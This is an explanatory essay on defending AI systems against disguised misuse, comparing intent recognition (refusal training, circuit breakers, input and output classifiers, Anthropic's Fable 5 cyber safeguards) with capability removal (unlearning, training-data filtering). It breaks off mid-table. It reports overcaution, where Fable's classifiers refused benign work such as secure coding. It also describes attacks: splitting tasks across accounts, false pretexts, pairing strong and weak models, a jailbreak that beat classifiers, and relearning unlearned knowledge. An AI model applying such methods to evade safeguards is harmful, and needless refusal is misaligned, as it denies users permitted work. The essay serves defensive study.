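# Capability removal and intent recognition as defences against disguised misuse of AI

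## What disguised misuse is and the two ways to defend against it

Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, answer questions and do technical work for almost anyone who asks. Much of this help is *dual-use*, meaning that it can serve both legitimate and harmful purposes. An explanation of how a virus spreads can help a nursing student, but it can also help someone who wants to spread one. Developers mostly respond by training their models to refuse harmful requests, and many add classifiers, separate models that screen users' inputs and the model's outputs. Someone who wants harmful help can attack these safeguards directly with a *jailbreak*, an input that gets a model to produce content its developer prohibits. They can also ask only for things that the developer allows.

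*Disguised misuse* means getting an AI to help with a harmful project through requests that look legitimate on their own. One form is *decomposition*, in which the attacker splits a harmful task into acceptable requests and combines the answers elsewhere. The other is *pretext*, in which the attacker lies about who they are or why they are asking, for example by claiming to be testing the security of their own network.

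Defences follow two broad strategies. *Intent recognition* covers any defence that acts only after judging a request, conversation or answer to be harmful. *Capability removal* leaves the model without the hazardous knowledge or skill, so nobody has to judge the request.

### A task in three pieces

Suppose a harmful task needs three pieces of help, A, B and C. Honest people regularly ask for each of them, and no single piece completes the task. An attacker requests A from one account, B from another and C from a third, then combines the answers on a private computer. Each request looks ordinary on its own. A student also asks for A, for coursework, and has no interest in B or C. The student's question is a *matched benign request*, meaning an honest user's request for the same piece of help that an attacker needs.

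*Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two possible worlds. In both, the service receives the same requests for A, B and C, in the same order and from the same accounts, so its records are identical. In one world the accounts belong to strangers, and in the other a single person pools the answers.

A task counts as disguised misuse only if the service refuses it when someone asks for it outright. The attacker's own local model must also be unable to finish the task without the service, yet able to split it into several requests that a filter should allow individually. These conditions matter when comparing defences because they exclude attacks that never needed the service and requests that an ordinary filter should have caught.

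An attacker who uses a pretext may ask for something much closer to the whole task and attach a story that excuses it, so the text contains both a warning sign and an explanation for it. A person or classifier then has to decide whether to believe the explanation, a decision that doesn't arise with decomposition because the requests contain no warning sign to explain.

### Why a request for piece A raises no alarm

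As a language model processes text, it computes long lists of numbers called activations. A *harm representation* is the pattern of activations by which a model marks a request as harmful. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, located one in three openly available chat models of seven or eight billion parameters. They recorded the activations at the last word-fragment of the user's instruction, averaged them over harmful instructions, did the same for harmless ones, and took the difference. To classify a new request with activations *h*, they compared its similarity to two averages:

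s(h) = cos(h, average for refused harmful requests) − cos(h, average for accepted harmless requests)

A positive score places the request on the harmful side.

The model encodes its decision to refuse elsewhere, at the end of the full input, after the formatting text that follows the user's words. To separate refusal from harmfulness, the researchers took harmless instructions and added a question about whether the instruction could cause harm. Pushing the activations along the harmfulness direction moved the model's answer towards yes. When they pushed along the refusal direction instead, the model still answered no. Some jailbreaks also weaken the refusal signal while leaving the harmfulness signal largely in place.

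This is mildly encouraging. A cover story for a plainly harmful request might stop the model from refusing without erasing the mark, and one family of jailbreaks in the study, persuasive rephrasing, is fairly close to a cover story. But the underlying requests in those jailbreaks were harmful as written. These experiments do not settle the harder case, in which a false account changes what the request appears to be for.

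Piece A is even harder to detect. A model's activations depend only on the text it is given, so if the attacker and the student send the same words in a fresh conversation, the activations and the score are the same. The harm representation comes from contrasting requests that are harmful on their face with requests that are not, and A belongs to the second group. A may therefore never activate the representation, however well the model distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones, because the harm comes from combining A with B and C, which are not in the text.

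The operator could lower the threshold until the classifier flags A. Classifiers often block a band of probably harmless requests, called the *safety margin*, out of caution. With the lower threshold, the student's question would fall inside this margin.

### Where the problem came from

*LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, July 2023) gave an early formal statement of the problem. It defines censorship as a function that lets a string through if it belongs to a permissible set and otherwise replaces it with a permissible string, such as a refusal. In its threat model, Mosaic Prompts, a user who knows how the parts of a forbidden output fit together requests them in separate conversations. Each part is itself permissible, so the function works as intended, and the user can still assemble the forbidden output.

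The argument is theoretical and assumes an attacker who already understands the structure of the task, although the researchers add that the model itself might supply that structure. They also give two results about filters that judge meaning. No general algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary program behaves in a forbidden way, and no output filter can rule out that an innocent-looking string is a forbidden one encoded so that only the user can decode it. They conclude that providers should treat misuse as a computer-security problem and manage it with access controls and user monitoring.

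The follow-up, by Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Breach By A Thousand Leaks*, turned the idea into a measurement. It distinguishes a security adversary, who succeeds when the model emits a specific forbidden output, from an inferential adversary, who succeeds by becoming better informed. Jailbreakers are of the former type and decomposers of the latter. In the experiments a small attacking model wrote innocuous subquestions, sent them to a larger model behind input and output filters, collected the replies, and then answered the original forbidden question. The score was:

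leakage = p(after) × log( p(after) / p(before) )

Here *p* is the probability that the attacking model assigns to the correct answer before and after the exchange. The extra factor in front keeps trivial gains from counting for much. A rise from 0.001 to 0.009 and a rise from 0.1 to 0.9 are both ninefold, but the second scores a hundred times higher.

The test questions were multiple-choice items about biology and chemistry that a standard safety filter flagged as unsafe. With one attacking model, decomposition leaked 0.95 on the biology questions, against 0.43 for an automated jailbreak, and it set off the filters less often. Three of the four such comparisons were statistically significant; the exception was chemistry with the same attacking model. These results show that individually acceptable answers can leak information. They do not show that anyone could use that information to carry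 out a project, which takes much more than choosing the right option in an exam. The paper also proves that any mechanism that caps leakage to attackers limits what honest users with related questions can learn.

Both papers assume that every request is acceptable to the model that receives it. Many harmful tasks contain a step that no well-behaved model would perform, but *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt, June 2024) showed that this offers little protection. At each turn, the adversary sees all earlier outputs and chooses a prompt and one of several models to send it to. It wins if any output meets a malicious criterion. It sends the hard but benign steps to a capable model that refuses harmful requests, and the easy but malicious steps to a weak model that does not refuse them. In the running example, C might now be plainly harmful but simple,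 and the attacker could get it from a weak model instead of the service.

The researchers tested this on writing code with a deliberate security flaw. Claude 3 Opus, then Anthropic's strongest model, and Llama 2 70B, an openly downloadable model from Meta, each succeeded about 3% of the time or less alone. Together they reached 43%, the largest increase. Mixtral, another weak model, went only from 25% alone to 31% in combination, and a smaller Llama reached 4% in combination. Success generally rose as either partner became more capable, and no one jailbroke the strong model. The researchers acknowledge two main limitations: the questions were synthetic, and GPT-4 graded the answers instead of human experts.

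The adversary's abilities are deliberately limited, because a person who could do the whole task unaided would gain nothing from any model. This gain, usually called *uplift*, is how much more a person can do with a model than with other available tools.

### What the operator has to know

Intent recognition depends on information that separates the attacker's request from the matched benign one. This information may be in the wording, the rest of the conversation, earlier requests from the same account, or who the user is. Refusal training, classifiers, detectors that read the harm representation, and monitors that link requests over time are all forms of intent recognition, but they use different sources of information. The wording of piece A contains nothing useful, so the evidence has to come from another source.

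Capability removal doesn't require judging the request, but the operator must know in advance which domain is hazardous. *Data filtering* leaves hazardous text out of the training data. *Unlearning* changes an already trained model so that it no longer shows certain knowledge. A third method, *localization*, trains a model to store a chosen domain in a known set of parameters, which the operator can then delete.

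All of these depend on drawing the boundary well. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, warn that if developers misspecify what to unlearn, they will delete too much or too little. They planned to put the most dangerous knowledge out of reach by removing expert knowledge that borders on weapons work while keeping general science. They did this for biology and cybersecurity but not for chemistry, because they were unsure whether the safety gain would outweigh the damage to the model's general abilities.

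If A, B and C all fall inside the domain that the operator removes, the attacker can't get any of them, no matter how many accounts they use or what cover story they give. The student also loses access to A. If A is ordinary programming or first-year biology, no sensible boundary would include it, so removal does not stop that part of the attack. Splitting a task into sufficiently mundane pieces is therefore a problem for both strategies. How mundane the pieces of real harmful tasks can be is an open question.

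*Managed access* means giving a capability only to users whose identity or purpose someone has checked. Li and colleagues proposed combining it with unlearning, so that the public would use the unlearned model and approved researchers would use the original. The judgement is then about the person rather than the request, but a person who would lie to a chatbot may also lie on an application form.

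### How researchers measure hazardous knowledge

Most of the evidence on removal uses a single test, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark (WMDP). Experts in biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemistry wrote its four-option multiple-choice questions, and it cost over $200,000 to develop. Random guessing scores 25%. Li and colleagues count 4,157 questions, whereas *Exploration Hacking* (2026), a later paper that uses the benchmark, gives 3,668 for the public release.

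Publishing a test of dangerous knowledge would be dangerous, so the questions cover knowledge that precedes it, borders on it or forms a component of it. To check whether these questions are a good proxy, Li and colleagues also tested two models on 122 biology questions that they considered too sensitive to publish. Both models scored about the same on the private questions as on the public ones, before and after unlearning. This is reasonable support for the proxy, although the private questions were also multiple-choice.

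The weak point is the multiple-choice format. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) found in *Deep Ignorance* that always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on the biology part, so a model that knows no virology could reach that score by picking up this habit. Conversely, when an intervention pushes a score down to 25%, some of the drop may come from the model losing test-taking skills rather than biology knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues built two cleaner subsets. One has the 868 questions left after they dropped those that three other models could answer from the options alone. The other has 1,076 questions, on which the model rates each answer separately without seeing the others. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026) still reports its unlearning results on the original biology and cybersecurity questions.

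Li and colleagues take a low score as a sign that a model probably lacks the knowledge to help with misuse. They caution that a high score does not make a model dangerous, because the model may be unable to combine the facts into a sequence of steps. Decomposition makes that limitation less reassuring, because the attacker or a second model can combine the facts instead.

### Hosted and open-weight models

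A *hosted* model runs on its developer's computers, and users reach it over the internet. The developer can screen requests and answers, monitor and close accounts, and quickly replace the model. Anyone can download, run and alter the parameters of an *open-weight* model. Its developer does not see the requests people make to these copies and, as O'Brien and colleagues stress, cannot recall them.

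Intent recognition is therefore mainly useful for hosted models. Someone who downloads a model can leave out the classifiers that came with it and strip out its refusals with a modest amount of further training, known as fine-tuning. Capability removal remains in the downloaded parameters, but the user can try to teach the model the missing knowledge again. Li and colleagues designed their unlearning method for hosted models and report that it does not prevent relearning in open ones. How much retraining a removal method can withstand is thus a central test for open-weight models. For hosted models, this matters chiefly where the developer sells fine-tuning as a service, and the developer can then also apply unlearning after the customer's training and before the model goes into use.

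Attackers can combine hosted and open-weight models. Jones and colleagues tested using a hosted model for the difficult work and an open-weight model for the part the hosted model refused. How well any safeguard on a hosted service protects against misuse therefore depends partly on which open-weight models people can already download.

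## The case for judging each request

Refusal training is the oldest of these defences. A language model fresh from its initial training continues whatever text it receives, and it will often continue a harmful request with a harmful answer. To change that, developers collect example requests, sort them into harmful and harmless under a written policy, and pair each with the reply they want: a refusal for the harmful ones, a full answer for the rest. They then adjust the model to make those replies more probable, which amounts to maximising this sum over the examples:

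log p(refusal | harmful request) + log p(full answer | harmless request)

Many developers add a round of reinforcement learning, in which the model writes several replies, a scoring model rates them, and training favours the higher-rated ones. Without the harmless requests that make up half of the data, the model would learn to refuse everything.

People make the first judgement of harm when they sort the training examples, and the trained model makes another whenever it receives a request that nobody sorted. An attacker who uses a pretext is trying to mislead the model's judgement. Security staff who test their own networks explain to chatbots what they are doing. A developer who wants to serve them must train the model to accept such explanations, but an attacker can give the same explanation falsely.

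Refusal training also tends to be shallow. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) compared models before and after safety training and found that the training had mostly changed the first few word fragments of the reply. If an attacker gets the model to start complying, the training does little to make it refuse later in the reply.

### Circuit breaking

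In *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024) targeted the harmful answer instead of the request. They reasoned that an attacker can phrase a request in endless ways, but the model must pass through similar internal states whenever it writes the harmful content. Their method, *circuit breaking*, disrupts those states, so the model's output becomes incoherent partway through a harmful answer.

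The training uses two sets of examples: harmful exchanges, in which an assistant complies, and benign ones. The researchers freeze one copy of the model and train another. They run each example through both copies and compare the activations in chosen layers, *h_old* from the frozen copy and *h_new* from the trained one:

harmful term = max(0, cos(h_old, h_new)), on harmful examples

benign term = ‖h_old − h_new‖, on benign examples

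loss = α(1 − t/2T) × harmful term + α(t/2T) × benign term

Here *t* is the current training step, *T* is the total number of steps and α is a constant. The cosine is 1 when two lists of numbers point in the same direction and 0 when they are perpendicular. The two copies start out identical, so the harmful term starts at 1, and training lowers it by turning the new activations away from their original direction. Once they are perpendicular, the term is zero and no longer turns them. The benign term is a plain distance, which stays at zero only while the trained copy processes benign text as the frozen one does. During training, the weight on the harmful term falls from α to α/2, while the weight on the benign term rises from zero to α/2.

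The researchers tried this on two open-weight models, Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B. A range of attacks that the training had not included succeeded close to 90% less often, with little loss on tests of general ability. Schwinn and Geisler (2024), in *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers*, then modified one kind of attack and reached a 100% success rate against the same models. Their attack alters the numerical form of the model's input, so the attacker needs access to the parameters. It is therefore a serious problem for open-weight models but less so for hosted ones.

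Disguised misuse is a problem for circuit breaking because of the benign term in its loss. An honest request for piece A belongs among the benign examples, so the loss penalises any change in how the model handles it. The developer could move everything about A's subject into the harmful set, but this would turn circuit breaking into a kind of unlearning. Li and colleagues' unlearning method has much the same structure, with one term that disturbs activations on hazardous text and another that preserves them elsewhere.

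### Classifiers on inputs and outputs

A developer can also leave the main model unchanged and put separate models around it. An input classifier reads the request before the main model answers. An output classifier reads the answer as the main model writes it and can stop it midway.

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes how Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, built an input classifier and an output classifier. The researchers listed permitted and forbidden kinds of content, had a language model generate example requests and answers for each kind, and rewrote many of them in the styles that jailbreakers use. They trained both classifiers on the results. At each word fragment, the output classifier estimates whether the complete answer will be harmful. In an automated test with synthetic jailbreaks, 86% of attempts succeeded against the unprotected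 model and 4.4% against the protected one.

To change what the classifiers block, the developer edits the list, generates new examples and retrains the classifiers, which takes much less work than retraining the main model. The output classifier catches some attacks that the input classifier misses, because a harmless-looking prompt can still produce a forbidden answer. Neither classifier can detect what the user asks from another account or does with the answer afterwards.

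### Anthropic's cyber classifiers

Anthropic used this kind of judgement in a commercial product, Fable 5, released in June 2026. Fable 5 was more capable than any model the company had made generally available, and Anthropic added classifiers for cybersecurity and biology. When a classifier fires, an older and weaker model, Opus 4.8, usually answers instead. Anthropic also released Mythos 5, a version without the same cyber restrictions, to selected organisations.

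Anthropic sorts cyber requests into four categories:

| Category | Examples | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems, malware development | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing (authorised attacks that test a system's defences), exploit development | Block until Anthropic can limit access to known good actors |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning publicly accessible systems, finding flaws that other models or tools can already find | Allow in general, but block a large fraction as a safety margin |
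| Benign use | Debugging, secure coding, patching, incident response, education | Allow |

Anthropic's top category includes some techniques that it acknowledges defenders regularly use, such as evading detection tools. It prohibits them because they offer attackers far more than they offer defenders, so the user's intentions do not define the category. Taking malware apart to learn how it works counts as benign, while debugging malware is prohibited, so two questions about the same program can fall at opposite ends of the scheme.

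High-risk dual use is the category that matters most for disguised misuse. It covers the daily work of people whom companies pay to attack their systems. In Anthropic's view, the legitimate and harmful versions of this work differ only in context: "who is doing the work, and under what authorization?" A classifier that reads text cannot check either, so Anthropic chose to block the whole category for now.

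One entry in this category is "high-uplift" vulnerability finding, which means finding security flaws that other widely available models would miss. Anthropic blocks this but permits searching for flaws that those models would catch. The distinction is hard for a classifier to apply because a user who submits code for checking may not know how hard its flaws are to find, so the classifier has to estimate that before anyone has found them.

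Under the safety margin, a request is blocked unless it looks very clearly safe. Anthropic made this margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier launch and expected the false alarms to frustrate users.

The classifiers did well in their first tests. The Hacker News (2026) reports that they stopped Fable 5 from making any progress on offensive tasks in an internal evaluation, and that an outside partner found the model complied with no harmful single-turn requests, even with 30 publicly known jailbreak techniques. But the internal evaluation did not try to evade the safeguards, and the outside partner's requests were openly harmful and sent one at a time. An attacker who disguises a project sends requests that are less obviously harmful, often over many turns.

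A jailbreak technique soon got past the classifiers and prompted US export controls, and Anthropic suspended access to both models on 12 June. By the start of July it had restored access with a new classifier that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases, according to *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026). That figure covers one technique that Anthropic already knew about, and its classifiers could still miss others.

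The latest generation keeps this arrangement. Anthropic's 9 November announcement, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), describes the two as the same underlying model, with strong cyber and biology safeguards on Fable and an application process for organisations that want Mythos. *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the commentator thezvi's review of the models' system card (the developer's report on a model's abilities and risks), likens the new cyber safeguards to those on Opus 5.5, another current Anthropic model.

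Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) lists penetration testing, exploit generation and most biology research among the tasks that Fable 5.2 blocks. TecnoAndroid's *Claude Mythos 5.2 scova più bug* adds some vulnerability research involving binary files (compiled software). High-risk dual-use work therefore remains blocked for the general public five months after the first launch.

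### Judging the answer instead of the asker

Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) argued in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* that refusal training makes a model either comply fully or refuse outright, depending on how it interprets the user's intent. This approach suits openly malicious requests but works badly for dual-use questions, where a general answer may be harmless while a detailed one helps an attacker.

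Under *safe-completion* training, the model instead learns to give the most helpful answer that stays within the safety policy. During reinforcement learning, the researchers score each answer for safety and for helpfulness and multiply the two:

reward = helpfulness × safety

An answer that badly violates the policy receives almost no reward, however useful it would be. A curt refusal is safe but unhelpful, so it also receives little. The highest reward for a dual-use question often goes to an answer that explains the principle, leaves out the operational detail and points to a legitimate source of further help. A refusal that gives reasons and offers safe alternatives also receives credit for helpfulness.

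OpenAI used safe-completion training for GPT-5, released in August 2025. Its researchers compared GPT-5 with o3, an earlier refusal-trained model, and compared two experimental models that differed in their safety training. In both comparisons, they found that the safe-completion model was more helpful and safer, especially on dual-use prompts, and that its remaining policy violations were less severe. The second comparison is more informative because GPT-5 and o3 differ in many ways besides safety training. OpenAI ran both comparisons itself and judged safety by its own policy.

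A false story helps an attacker less here, because the answer no longer depends on whether the user seems truthful. Suppose an attacker with an invented job and a student with a real essay to write both ask about piece A. If only an outline of A is safe to share, both should get just the outline, so the student loses the details along with the attacker.

The reward does less against decomposition because it scores one answer at a time. If the full answers to A, B and C each fall within the policy, the model should give all of them. The remaining failures are less severe, which might still help a little, since vaguer pieces are harder to assemble. Glukhov and colleagues measured how information accumulates across answers, which this reward leaves out.

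OpenAI's GPT-5 system card also describes a two-stage biology monitor used alongside the training. A fast classifier checks only whether the content is about biology, and a slower reasoning model then assesses how dangerous the answer is.

### What judgement preserves

Developers who favour judging each request point to the people who need the capability. Anthropic argues that finding vulnerabilities and disclosing them responsibly helps defenders more than attackers, because defenders learn what to fix, and notes that the US government has long taken the same view. A model without this skill could not help defenders find these flaws.

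Results from Mythos 5.2 give some idea of how much defenders could lose from capability removal. Help Net Security reports that the model rediscovered 89.6% of 1,829 published vulnerabilities in Anthropic's own benchmark, against 81.3% for Opus 5.5 with its safeguards disabled. An unnamed security firm told Anthropic that every other frontier model it had tested missed one in six of the confirmed bugs that Mythos found. Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, said that the new model roughly doubled its predecessor's vulnerability discovery metrics across their respective scanning campaigns. This evidence comes from Anthropic and its customers, but it concerns working software, and defenders would most regret losing the ability to find bugs that only one model can detect.

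Still, removal does not have to deprive these organisations, because a developer can combine it with managed access, much as Anthropic now offers Fable to the public and Mythos to approved organisations. Classifiers have a clearer advantage for ordinary users. Anthropic said at launch that the fallback occurred in under 5% of sessions, so in the rest these users had the full abilities of Mythos 5 for programming, writing and science. Whether unlearning could preserve those skills equally well depends on how far hazardous skills can be separated from general ones.

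The second argument is that the developer can correct a judgement after release. Anthropic tuned the first Fable 5 classifiers conservatively to ship quickly, tightened them after the June jailbreak, and then loosened them. In August, it announced a change that cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in its testing, mainly to let through everyday questions about health and education (*Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*, 2026). Anthropic counted about 55% fewer blocks with Fable 5.2 than with Fable 5.1, and says the safeguards are equally robust.

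An error in a filtered training set would be much harder to fix than a misplaced boundary for blocking requests, because the developer would have to teach the model the missing material. But a boundary that is easy to move can also be moved for poor reasons, including complaints from paying customers. Outsiders can notice when blocks become rarer, but they have a much harder time checking that the remaining blocks still catch the dangerous requests. For this they depend largely on the company's word and on testers the company admits.

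Holders of this view also want to measure harm by uplift instead of by how alarming a request sounds. Anthropic's draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale rates a jailbreak on four axes:

- capability gain, or how far the technique takes an attacker beyond existing tools
- breadth, or how many distinct offensive tasks it works on
- ease of weaponization, or how little effort turns it into a working attack
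- discoverability, or how easily an attacker can obtain it

The scores add up to a provisional level from 0 to 4, and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. Reviewers can raise the level but not lower it. If the capability gain is zero, the scoring stops and the jailbreak counts as informational.

Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a flaw in a widely used piece of software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to the flaw that month, when no other tool could find it, would have been serious. A jailbreak with the same result today scores zero, because every scanner detects the flaw. A developer who uses classifiers can adjust to such changes by unblocking a task once other models can do it.

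The scale fits jailbreaks better than disguised misuse. A jailbreak produces output that the classifier should have stopped, and reviewers can assess how much that output added to the attacker's abilities. When an attacker collects three permitted answers, there is no jailbreak to rate, and each answer alone may add almost nothing. Anthropic's closest provision for this case lets reviewers raise the level when several findings combine into a worse risk. A version for decomposition would have to measure the uplift from the combined answers.

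### When the request gives no signal

The main objection, raised in piece A, is that when an attacker and a student send the same words, a classifier must either allow both requests or block both. Refusal training and circuit breaking have the same limitation. Conversation history and account records may help distinguish the two in some cases, and Fable 5.2's safeguards do monitor usage across several requests, but a careful attacker can spread the requests out so that they are hard to link.

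Defenders of classifiers can answer that operators can block by topic, so classifiers don't need to judge intent. If exploit development is off limits to everyone, it doesn't matter whether a user claims to be testing their own network or whether the claim is true. The classifier only has to recognise exploit development, which is much easier than judging whether the user is honest.

This is a good defence against pretexts, and Anthropic's treatment of high-risk dual use largely adopts it. But the operator then no longer distinguishes attackers from honest users and withholds the capability from both. The system card for the first generation reports that Fable 5 performs similarly to Opus 4.8 on cyber tasks because the classifiers detect cyber use effectively and hand it to Opus 4.8, although the stronger underlying model scores far higher on skills such as exploit development. For members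 of the public, this is close to using a model that never had the skill.

Users noticed at once that the block was broad. SC Media quoted Valentina Palmiotti, head of X-Force Offensive Research at IBM, who said that Fable rejected anything "tangentially cyber related", including a request to read a blog post. The security researcher Matt Suiche said that even asking for secure code triggered the safeguards. Secure coding is on Anthropic's list of benign uses, so these refusals were errors by the company's standards. Such errors are likely when a classifier responds to the subject of a request because it cannot verify the purpose.

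Unlike removal, blocking by topic leaves the capability in the model's parameters. If a jailbreak hides the topic from the classifier, the attacker can use the model's full capability, as the events of June suggest. Topic blocking also requires judgement. Anthropic says that context can change what it blocks in both dual-use categories, and an invented context may get past any classifier that takes context into account.

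A topic block also works only if at least one of the attacker's requests has to fall inside the topic. If piece C is exploit development, the block stops the attacker there, however well the other requests blend in. But if the attacker can manage with debugging, general programming and questions about old vulnerabilities, all three requests are among the benign uses that Anthropic intends Fable to answer.

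## The case for removing the hazardous knowledge

After capability removal, a jailbreak cannot extract the hazardous knowledge, however the request is disguised, because the model does not have it. A topic block leaves that knowledge in the model, where a jailbreak can still reach it.

The argument matters most for open-weight models, whose developers can't rely on classifiers, account records or refusals. In 2025 O'Brien and colleagues cited estimates that open-weight models trail closed ones by only six to twelve months. A skill that one company guards with classifiers this year may therefore appear next year in a model that anyone can download. The only protection in that model is whatever its developer built into the parameters.

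Removal can also be useful for hosted models, because a developer can test it with attacks that users can't carry out. If someone who can alter the model's parameters fails to restore a capability, someone who can only write prompts is unlikely to succeed. Researchers who write *safety cases*, structured arguments that a system is acceptably safe, would count that failure as strong evidence that the model lacks the capability.

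All of this depends on the knowledge really being absent, and for the cheapest method of removal it mostly isn't.

### Unlearning a trained model

The cheapest time to remove knowledge is after training, when the developer already has a finished model and needs only to change it a little. Li and colleagues published a method for this along with the WMDP benchmark. They called it Representation Misdirection for Unlearning, or RMU. Like circuit breaking, it compares a frozen copy of the model with a copy in training, and it uses one set of hazardous texts and one of harmless texts. Circuit breaking turns the activations on harmful text away from their old direction. RMU drives them towards a single meaningless target:

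forget term = average of ‖h_new − c·u‖², over hazardous text

retain term = average of ‖h_new − h_old‖², over harmless text

loss = forget term + α × retain term

Here *h_old* and *h_new* are the activations of the frozen and the trained copy at one chosen layer, and the averages run over *tokens*, the word fragments that a model reads and writes. The target *u* is a random vector of length one, which the researchers draw once and keep fixed. The constant *c* sets how large the activations should become, and α sets the weight of the retain term. Li and colleagues found that very large activations in an early layer make it hard for later layers to process the text. They needed to adjust only the chosen layer and the two before it, so the method takes little compute even for big models.

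The hazardous texts for biology were the research papers on which the WMDP questions were based, and those for cybersecurity were passages from GitHub. The researchers kept the test questions out of the training because they wanted the method to generalise from samples of a domain to the whole domain. The harmless texts came from Wikipedia. Li and colleagues had also collected texts on neighbouring subjects, such as general biology, but RMU worked better when the harmless texts were clearly different from the hazardous ones, since similar texts retaught the model what it was losing.

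RMU worked as intended on the benchmark. Zephyr-7B, an openly available chat model, fell from 63.7% to 31.2% on the biology questions and from 44.0% to 28.2% on the cybersecurity questions, where guessing scores 25% on both. Its score on MMLU, a general exam covering 57 subjects, fell by one point. A model with 34 billion parameters fell from 75.3% to 30.7% in biology and lost two points on MMLU. Three older unlearning methods tested on Zephyr all removed less knowledge and did more damage. SCRUB, the best of the three on biology, lowered the biology score only to 43.8%, and it cut the model's score on a test of conversation from 7.33 to 1.43, compared with 7.10 after RMU.

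### Hiding or removing?

A model that scores near chance may have lost the knowledge, or it may still have it and fail to use it. To tell the difference, *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (Łucki, Wei and colleagues, 2024) counts unlearning as a failure if anyone can recover a significant part of the score without changing the parameters, or by further training on data that has little or nothing to do with the missing knowledge. Text about another subject can't teach a model virology, so if training on it restores the model's virology score, the model still had the knowledge.

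The researchers applied this test to the published RMU version of Zephyr. For comparison, they gave the original Zephyr ordinary refusal training on the same hazardous subjects. Both models scored under 30% on the biology questions, against 64.4% for the unmodified Zephyr. Further training on ten passages unrelated to the tested material raised the RMU model's score to 61.6% and the refusal-trained model's to 57.0%. Changing only the RMU model's activations while it ran, and not its parameters, restored the full score. Łucki and colleagues concluded that unlearning methods mostly obscure knowledge, much as refusal training does.

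Most of these techniques require access to the parameters, which users of a hosted model don't have. The results are therefore stronger evidence of RMU's known weakness in open-weight models than of its failure behind a company's interface. Łucki and colleagues also found text that restored much of the score when placed before a question, but they used the parameters to find it. Negative preference optimisation, another unlearning method in the study, withstood most of the attacks better than RMU but caused a bigger drop on MMLU.

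How RMU suppresses knowledge matters for disguised misuse. Its loss trains the model to disturb its activations on hazardous text and leave them alone on harmless text, so the trained model must be able to tell the two apart. Łucki and colleagues describe RMU as adding noise once the model detects hazardous material, and they designed their prompt attack to prevent that detection. They make the same point more bluntly about a method called ECO, which they call "no different to a safety filter". In ECO, a separate detector spots prompts about an unlearned subject and corrupts them before they reach the model.

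Suppression triggered by a topic is therefore a form of recognition, even when the recognition happens inside the model. Like a topic block, it fails if the model doesn't detect the topic, and all the suppressed knowledge becomes available again. An attacker might achieve this without a jailbreak by splitting a project into pieces that don't resemble the hazardous texts.

Work from 2026 mostly agrees with Łucki and colleagues. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a survey, separates three outcomes. In behavioural suppression, the model stops giving the answers but may still contain them. In attenuation, its internal traces of the knowledge are weaker. In true forgetting, it behaves like a model trained from scratch without the data. The survey classes most methods that use gradients to adjust the model's outputs as behavioural suppression, and calls true forgetting an open challenge.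 *Position* (2026), a paper on the overuse of the term "machine unlearning", applies the same retrained-from-scratch standard and finds that many methods called unlearning don't guarantee meeting it. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2026) conjectures that existing methods suppress the output while the hidden activations keep the knowledge. This fits the earlier results, but a claim about all existing methods is much harder to establish than the failure of one.

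Even if unlearning erased single facts perfectly, a model could often work them out from related facts left in place, according to *Making LLMs Truly Forget* (2026). This is decomposition again, except that the model assembles the pieces. The finding suggests that a developer has to remove a region of knowledge, not just a list of forbidden answers. The paper proposes mapping the facts that support the target fact as a network, then unlearning the smallest set of links that cuts every route to it.

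### Filtering the training data

If hiding is what goes wrong, the obvious alternative is to make sure the model never learns the material. Someone still has to recognise hazardous text, but the recognition now happens before training and applies to documents. Their writers had no reason to disguise them from the filter, whereas an attacker can keep rewording a request until a classifier lets it through. (Somebody could plant disguised documents on the web for a future model to read, but that is a far slower and less certain attack.)

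In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien and colleagues built such a filter for biology that could contribute to weapons work. To make a keyword list, they used a language model to go through some 15,000 of the research papers behind WMDP and pick out scientific terms that rarely occur in ordinary text. After a second pass confirmed that each term was relevant to biological risk, they kept the 6,178 terms that appeared often enough in the hazardous papers compared with general biology papers. Any document with two or more of these terms went on to the second stage, a small classifier trained on about 198,000 examples, which sorted documents by what they were about.

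On a mixed test set, the keyword list caught 98% of the relevant documents, but fewer than half of the documents it flagged were relevant. Its entries include "inactivated vaccine" and "microcephaly" (a birth condition), which also appear in harmless documents. The classifier is meant to keep those documents from being removed.

The researchers trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, on about 550 billion tokens. The last 50 billion came from a richer mixture with many scientific papers and exercises, a stage they call annealing. They compared an unfiltered model with two main filtered ones:

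- The *strong filter* threw out everything the keyword list flagged, which was 8.42% of documents in the main stage and 9.36% in annealing.
- The *weak filter* did the same in the main stage but let the classifier review flagged documents in annealing, where it removed 4.96%.

Even filtering that used the classifier throughout added less than 1% to the computation needed for training. All the models trained on the same number of tokens, with other text replacing whatever was filtered out.

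O'Brien and colleagues then tested the models *closed-book*, with no reference text in the prompt, so the models had to answer from what they had learned. Random guessing scores 25% on each test.

| Model | All WMDP biology questions | Questions that models can't guess from the options | Rating each answer separately |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 52.8% | 43.2% | 36.3% |
| Strong filter | 39.9% | 34.7% | 24.4% |
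| Weak filter | 41.2% | 33.9% | 26.8% |

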